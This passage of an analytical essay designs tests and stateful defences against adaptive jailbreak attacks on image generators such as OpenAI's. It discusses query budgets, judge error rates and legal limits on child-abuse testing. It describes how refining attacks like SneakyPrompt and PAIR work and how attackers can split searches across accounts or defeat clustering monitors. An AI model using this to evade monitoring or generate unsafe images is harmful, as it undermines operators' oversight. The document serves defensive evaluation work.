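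All three should use the same starting prompts and judge. If they succeeded on 8%, 20% and 35% of goals, new wording would account for 12 points of the final rate and feedback for another 15. Reporting success within 1, 10, 30 and 100 requests would show whether the gain from feedback comes early or only after a long search.

The test would need at most 90,000 requests, which would be expensive for an outside researcher but is only about 13 times the number of pictures OpenAI generated for thinking mode. With 300 goals, a success rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

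The resend attack needs less data for the shorter budgets. If c of n identical requests succeed, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in 20 requests, the estimated chance of success within five is about 45%. The formula doesn't work for the refining attack, because its later prompts depend on earlier ones. There, the tester has to record which request produced the first success.

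Every attempt should be a fresh request without earlier messages or pictures. Otherwise, the test couldn't separate the effect of the attacker's memory from the effect of the target's. Testers could run the conversational version separately. They would also have to prevent account suspensions from ending runs early, or report suspensions as a separate result.

A search that stops at its first success, as SneakyPrompt's did, favours lucky seeds. Testers should therefore send each successful prompt 20 more times to see whether the attacker found a reliable weakness or got one lucky picture. These repeats should not count towards the query budget, since they measure the prompt after the search has ended.

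### A judge that is good enough for one attempt may fail over 100

A refining attack gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe pictures unsafe, and its errors are independent. If an attack produces 100 pictures for each goal, all of them safe, the judge will still record a success on about 63% of goals.

Even with a single attempt, false alarms matter when real successes are rare. If u is the true unsafe rate, s is the share of unsafe pictures the judge catches and f is the share of safe pictures it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

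m = su + f(1 − u)

With u = 1%, s = 90% and f = 1%, the measured rate is 1.89%, and more than half of the apparent successes are false. Testers who know s and f can work backwards:

u = (m − f) / (s − f)

The correction is unreliable when m is close to f, because a small error in f makes a large difference to u. It also applies to one batch of pictures, so it doesn't cover a refining attack, which keeps changing the pictures the judge assesses.

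OpenAI's use of ten judgments should reduce random mistakes, but it won't remove mistakes that the grader makes consistently. An attacker that uses the same grader for feedback will tend to find those. One solution is to use one grader to guide the search and have people check every apparent success at the end. People should also check a random sample of the pictures labelled safe, including borderline ones, which Zhao and colleagues left out when they validated their grader.

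### What else the test should record

The test also needs a control, ideally the same model without its safeguards. The April test comes close, since OpenAI graded the pictures before applying the two checks. However, the image system still had its own safety training, so the 22.0% and 6.7% rates don't measure a model with no safeguards.

The operator should also run the refining attack against each filter alone and against the full system. In April, OpenAI measured both filters on one fixed set of pictures, which shows how they handle the same prompts but not how an attacker would change prompts after the operator added another filter. When testing the full system, the operator should log which layer stopped each request, even if the attacker receives only a general error message.

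Finally, the test needs harmless requests, because a system that blocks everything would show no unsafe pictures in OpenAI's tables. Neither card reports how often the safeguards block acceptable requests in the main evaluation. If an operator banned scarves, the harmless set could include otters in collars, strips of orange wool and people in winter coats. Testers should measure refusals at the same filter settings they used for the attack. Otherwise, an operator could report attack results from a strict setting and a refusal rate from a lenient one.

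The two cards already contain some of this information.

| Measurement | April card (2.0) | September card (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Success by query budget | Not reported | Not reported |
| Repeated attempts | Thinking mode only, with results pooled | Not reported |
| Results for each filter | Reported | All blocks combined |
| Control | Pictures graded before blocking | Comparison with 2.0 |
| Judge checked against people | Not reported | Not reported |
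| Refusals of harmless requests | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI could fill several of these gaps without a new attack, by publishing results per prompt and adding harmless requests to its existing test.

### An outside test with much higher rates

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, a 2026 study led by Fudan University, found far more unsafe pictures on two other commercial image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested both with a standard benchmark and two attacks: Perception-Guided Jailbreak, which relies on lookalikes, and GenBreak, which is trained in advance.

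| Safe rate | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 52% | 40% |
| Worst case under attack | 54% | 19.67% |

Nano Banana Pro did slightly better under attack than on the ordinary benchmark, which suggests that the two tests used different goals or scoring. The rows are therefore more useful for comparing the models than for measuring the attacks' effect.

The tests also used different prompts, policies and judges, so OpenAI's result of about 99% safe outcomes doesn't show that its models are dozens of times safer. Both generators did badly on violent and disturbing content, some of which OpenAI's policy might allow. OpenAI writes that it now focuses less on whether a picture matches a list of forbidden subjects and more on "real harmful-output risk", which could reduce the number of pictures it counts as unsafe.

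The study found that Nano Banana Pro tended to alter requests to make the picture safer, while Seedream either blocked a request or produced something highly toxic. Seedream refused more often but had a much lower safe rate under attack, so a refusal count alone would wrongly suggest that it was the safer model. Both models also missed small unsafe elements in the background, much as Stable Diffusion's original filter missed forbidden content in a crowded scene.

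Ma and colleagues used more adaptive attacks on chat models than on image generators. The chat models often resisted fixed templates but were vulnerable to multi-turn attacks that gradually broke a harmful goal into parts. GPT-5.2 had a safe rate of 91.59% on standard benchmarks and 82% in the worst case under attack. Doubao 1.8 and Grok 4.1 Fast fell to 12% and 4% in the worst case. Perception-Guided Jailbreak, which they used on the image generators, doesn't revise its prompts in response to the target, so the image results don't show whether attacks that use feedback would reveal similar differences between image generators.

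### Pictures that testers may not create

Testers can't apply this protocol to every category, because a successful attack may create images that are themselves illegal. In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is a crime, and the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that this includes images made by AI. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* explains that developers therefore can't carry out safety tests that might produce such images.

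OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but its September table has no separate row for them. A partial alternative would be to run prompts through the text checks with the image generator disconnected, which would measure how often prompts bypass those checks without producing a picture. But this would not test the output filter, and in April's thinking mode the prompt check caught fewer than half of the unsafe pictures across all categories.

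The UK government proposed a legal route for this kind of testing in November 2025. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities to carry it out, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images online. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the change would allow testing before a model's release. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

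The proposal is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. Testers could examine whether a system was built or adapted to make prohibited material, or could be used to make it. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, make it an offence to break them, charge fees, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

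The Act became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 came into force on 29 June, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. No regulations setting up the scheme appear to have followed by early December, so developers and charities probably still lack this defence. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only some of the Act's provisions took effect in June. A separate offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to create child abuse images had not come into force by August.

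The list of offences also includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult, so a test for sexual deepfakes could itself be illegal if it used a real person's likeness.

An adaptive test needs stronger precautions than a fixed one because nobody reviews its prompts in advance. A search that rewards any unsafe picture, as FLIRT's does, could move from a permitted subject into an illegal one. Testers would need to exclude illegal categories from the goals and screen the attacker model's prompts with a separate check that can end the run before a prompt reaches the image generator. The attacker model should get no feedback from that check, or the model could learn to evade it.

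## Detecting refinement across separate requests

The company that runs a stateless generator can still log every request, and an attack that refines its prompts leaves a trail in that log, usually a run of similar requests, some of them blocked. If L(t) is the operator's log after request t, the operator can update it much as the attacker updates a(t):

L(t) = V(L(t−1), x(t), y(t))

Here V is whatever rule the operator chooses for adding to the log. The operator can then consult the log before answering the next request, which makes the service stateful even though the generator is still stateless. Zhao and colleagues' memory scanner read the turns of one conversation together, whereas this kind of defence has to connect requests that arrive separately.

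### How it worked for image classifiers

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would barely notice, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. An attacker who can only send pictures and read the labels has to find one by trial and error, often with thousands of nearly identical queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that series of queries, because recognising a single adversarial example had proved very difficult.

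Their defence keeps a temporary log for each account. A small neural network turns each picture into a fingerprint of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar fingerprints. The defence finds the 50 fingerprints in the account's log closest to the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the defence reports an attack, and the operator can close the account.

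The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, and set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training photographs would cause a false alarm. They ran two existing attacks without modifying them. Both always succeeded eventually, but the Boundary attack triggered 288 detections over an average of 14,720 queries, and the NES attack triggered 6,377 over 325,200. If the attacker lost an account with every detection, a single adversarial example would require hundreds or thousands of accounts.

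Both attacks triggered one detection for about every 51 queries, the highest rate the method allows, since it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the log after each detection. This delay hardly matters against an attack that needs thousands of queries, but it would make this version nearly useless for image generators. SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer averaged fewer than 25 queries per goal, so most of their searches would end before the defence could detect anything.

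*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) described a faster defence. It converts each picture into a set of one-way hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into the picture. A slightly altered picture keeps most of the same codes, so the system only has to count matches. It also compares each query with recent queries from all users, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker.

Blacklight detected four of the five attacks tested after 2 to 6 queries, and the Boundary attack after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary. The older defence by Chen and colleagues flagged under 2%, because it can flag at most one query in 51. When the operator rejected every flagged query, the attacks' success rate fell to 0% with Blacklight but was 78% to 100% with the older defence.

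### What changes when the queries are prompts

Li and colleagues left matching text to future work, and text is harder to match than pictures. "An otter in an orange scarf" and "a river animal with bright wool around its neck" describe much the same picture but have few words in common. Hashes of the text would catch near-copies, which might be enough for SneakyPrompt because it replaces only a few words. An attacker model that rewrites whole sentences changes the text much more than the meaning, so the operator would have to compare meanings, for example with embeddings.

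Detection is also difficult because people who make pictures refine their requests all the time, whereas few people have an honest reason to send a classifier hundreds of nearly identical photographs. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promotes the product for faster iteration and more control over rounds of editing. A designer who tries ten colours of scarf would leave a log much like an attacker's. The operator therefore has to identify similar requests and also judge whether they are harmful as a group.

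The closest test of such a defence used a chat model's filter. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) placed a monitor behind an ordinary filter that judged one query at a time. The monitor adds each query to the cluster of earlier queries closest to it in meaning, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Once a cluster has five members, a second language model reads a sample of them and decides whether the cluster is an attack. If so, the monitor blocks every later query that falls into it.

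PAIR bypassed the ordinary filter on 80% of 35 harmful goals. Adding the monitor reduced this to 9%, or about three goals. It also reduced the bypass rate from 77% to 0% for a second attack, whose only feedback is whether the filter blocked each query. These figures measure only bypasses per goal, since the researchers didn't judge any replies.

The attacks in this test may also have been easier to detect than attacks on an image generator would be. PAIR could send 9,600 queries per goal, about a hundred times its original budget, and every query contained the harmful request word for word. The image attacks reword the request and need far fewer queries. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of monitor on an image generator.

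Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues adapted. It was meant to catch cyberattacks divided among many accounts, but it also caught standard jailbreaks because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. Later work on image classifiers found that attackers who plan for defences like these can defeat them, and Sabolić and colleagues confirmed this for clustering monitors.

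These monitors didn't use pictures, but an image service could compare fingerprints of its pictures as well as the prompts, including pictures that the output filter blocked. If a refining attack is working, its pictures should increasingly resemble the goal and therefore one another, however much the wording changes. This wouldn't help with requests blocked before generation, and the designer with ten scarves would still look suspicious.

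Monitoring for repeated requests can't detect an attack that succeeds on the first request the operator receives, as Divide-and-Conquer or MMA-Diffusion may. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for attacks on classifiers and recommended combining their defence with one that resists examples prepared in advance.

### Four million false alarms a week

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with its products in September. By November 2026, according to OpenAI, the total was 4 billion. If OpenAI checked every image and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would have about 4 million false alarms a week, and the number would grow with use.

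How many of the flags would be correct depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of images that belong to an attack, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

OpenAI doesn't publish π, the share of images that are attack images. If π were one in 100,000, there would be 40,000 attack images a week, and a check that caught 90% of them would find 36,000.

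| False-alarm rate | False alarms per week | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 40,000 | 47% |

Even if the false-alarm rate were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. Reviewing 4 million flags a week at 30 seconds each would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 800 people working full time.

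Existing monitors are far from matching the bottom row. The one tested by Sabolić and colleagues blocked 3.5% of ordinary chat requests, ten times as many as the filter alone. At that rate, an image service with 4 billion requests a week would wrongly block about 140 million of them. The monitor used general-purpose models with written instructions, so a purpose-built one might do better. Chen and colleagues achieved a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but they tested unrelated photographs in random order. People refining their own pictures would probably set off more false alarms, and Chen and colleagues noted that a real service might need a rate below 0.1%.

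An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring closer matches, but will miss more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe this trade-off as fundamental and derive upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect. They note that developers usually set the thresholds by hand, based on what works in experiments.

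When Brown and colleagues tested streams with 10 or 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, their monitor's advantage narrowed as the ordinary traffic grew very large. In the example above, harmless images outnumber attack images by about 100,000 to one.

### Acting on accounts instead of images

Much of the problem comes from acting on every flag. An operator could instead wait until an account has several. Suppose an honest user makes 100 images a month, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged. The chance of at least one flag that month is about 9.5%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.015%.

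False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though. Someone who makes posters for horror films may set off the same check every week, while most users never do. Waiting for three flags also gives an attacker more time, and a search that needs only three queries may finish before the operator acts. If the operator counts flags separately for each account, an attacker can divide the search among several accounts.

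An operator can also respond to a flag with something milder than a ban. It might make a suspicious account wait ten minutes between requests, which would stretch a 15-query search to more than two hours. An honest user would lose some time but keep the account. The check itself needn't slow everyone down. Brown and colleagues sent only a small share of requests to their more compute-intensive second monitor, and the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

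Chen and colleagues suggested delaying bans so that attackers would find it harder to tell which query had exposed them. This makes sense when an attack takes thousands of queries, but on an image generator, the few more requests that the delay allows might be enough to get the unsafe picture.

OpenAI reviews some image use afterwards and can act against accounts. Its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions wider "offline and online monitoring and enforcement", but gives details only for biological risks. For those, OpenAI uses automated systems, human reviewers and signals from the model that checks images, and suspends accounts in some cases where it finds a continuing pattern of misuse. The card doesn't say how many accounts were suspended or how many attempts count as a pattern. A review hours later can stop an attacker's next search, but the image from the last one has already been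 delivered.

OpenAI has been more specific about child sexual abuse material. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that someone who tries to find such material in ChatGPT now gets a warning and loses access for 24 hours, and OpenAI removes the conversation. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

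In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its new detector for uploaded images would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. In the example of 4 million flags, a similar reduction would cut the number of reviewers needed from more than 800 to about 430. But that detector looks for one kind of content in a single picture, while a monitor for refinement has to recognise a pattern of behaviour that honest users share.

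### What the operator has to keep

Storing the fingerprints would be cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that an account making 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would need about 5.5 gigabytes, which would cost $0.14 a month at 2019 prices. The risk to privacy is harder to reduce. Prompts can reveal a user's health, politics or sexual interests, and a log that links them reveals more than any single prompt.

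The two classifier defences limit this by storing less. Chen and colleagues store 256 numbers instead of the picture, partly because storing users' pictures creates a privacy risk. Li and colleagues store only hashes and assume that the operator deletes its records every day or two.

Neither approach fits prompts very well. A hash can show that two requests match, but a reviewer can't use it to tell whether the requests are harmful. The monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested needs the original queries, and its clusters contain queries from many users. An operator could delete the text after a few days, but would then miss any search that lasted longer. It could also keep text only for requests that a filter had flagged as suspicious, but might then lose the harmless-looking attempts that connect them.

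### Testing the service as well as the filters

If testers exempt their accounts from suspension, their results measure the filters and the image model, but not the full service, which might suspend an ordinary attacker's account before a long attack is finished.

The difference could be large. Let p be the chance that a request succeeds, and h the chance that the operator suspends the account after a failed request. Within k requests, the chance of success before suspension is

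p(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − h)

With p = 2% and k = 100, an attacker with an exempt account succeeds on about 87% of goals. If h is 5%, an attacker with an ordinary account succeeds on about 29%. With three ordinary accounts used in turn, and up to 100 requests from each, the attacker succeeds on about 64%. The figure could be higher for a refining attack, because the attacker keeps the record of earlier attempts after a suspension and can start the next account with better prompts.

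An operator should therefore run an adaptive test once with the testers exempt from enforcement, to measure how much the filters can withstand, and once under ordinary enforcement, to measure how much enforcement adds. For the ordinary run, testers should report success by the number of accounts used as well as the number of requests, following Chen and colleagues, who treated accounts as the attacker's main cost. Testers should also count the unsafe pictures returned before each suspension.

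If testers run 300 goals at once against a monitor that compares accounts, the monitor may link the runs and block some because of others, which would make the service look safer against a lone attacker than it is. Each run therefore needs its own copy of the log, filled with the same ordinary traffic. That traffic should include people who refine harmless pictures over many requests, so the test also measures how many of them the operator would suspend.
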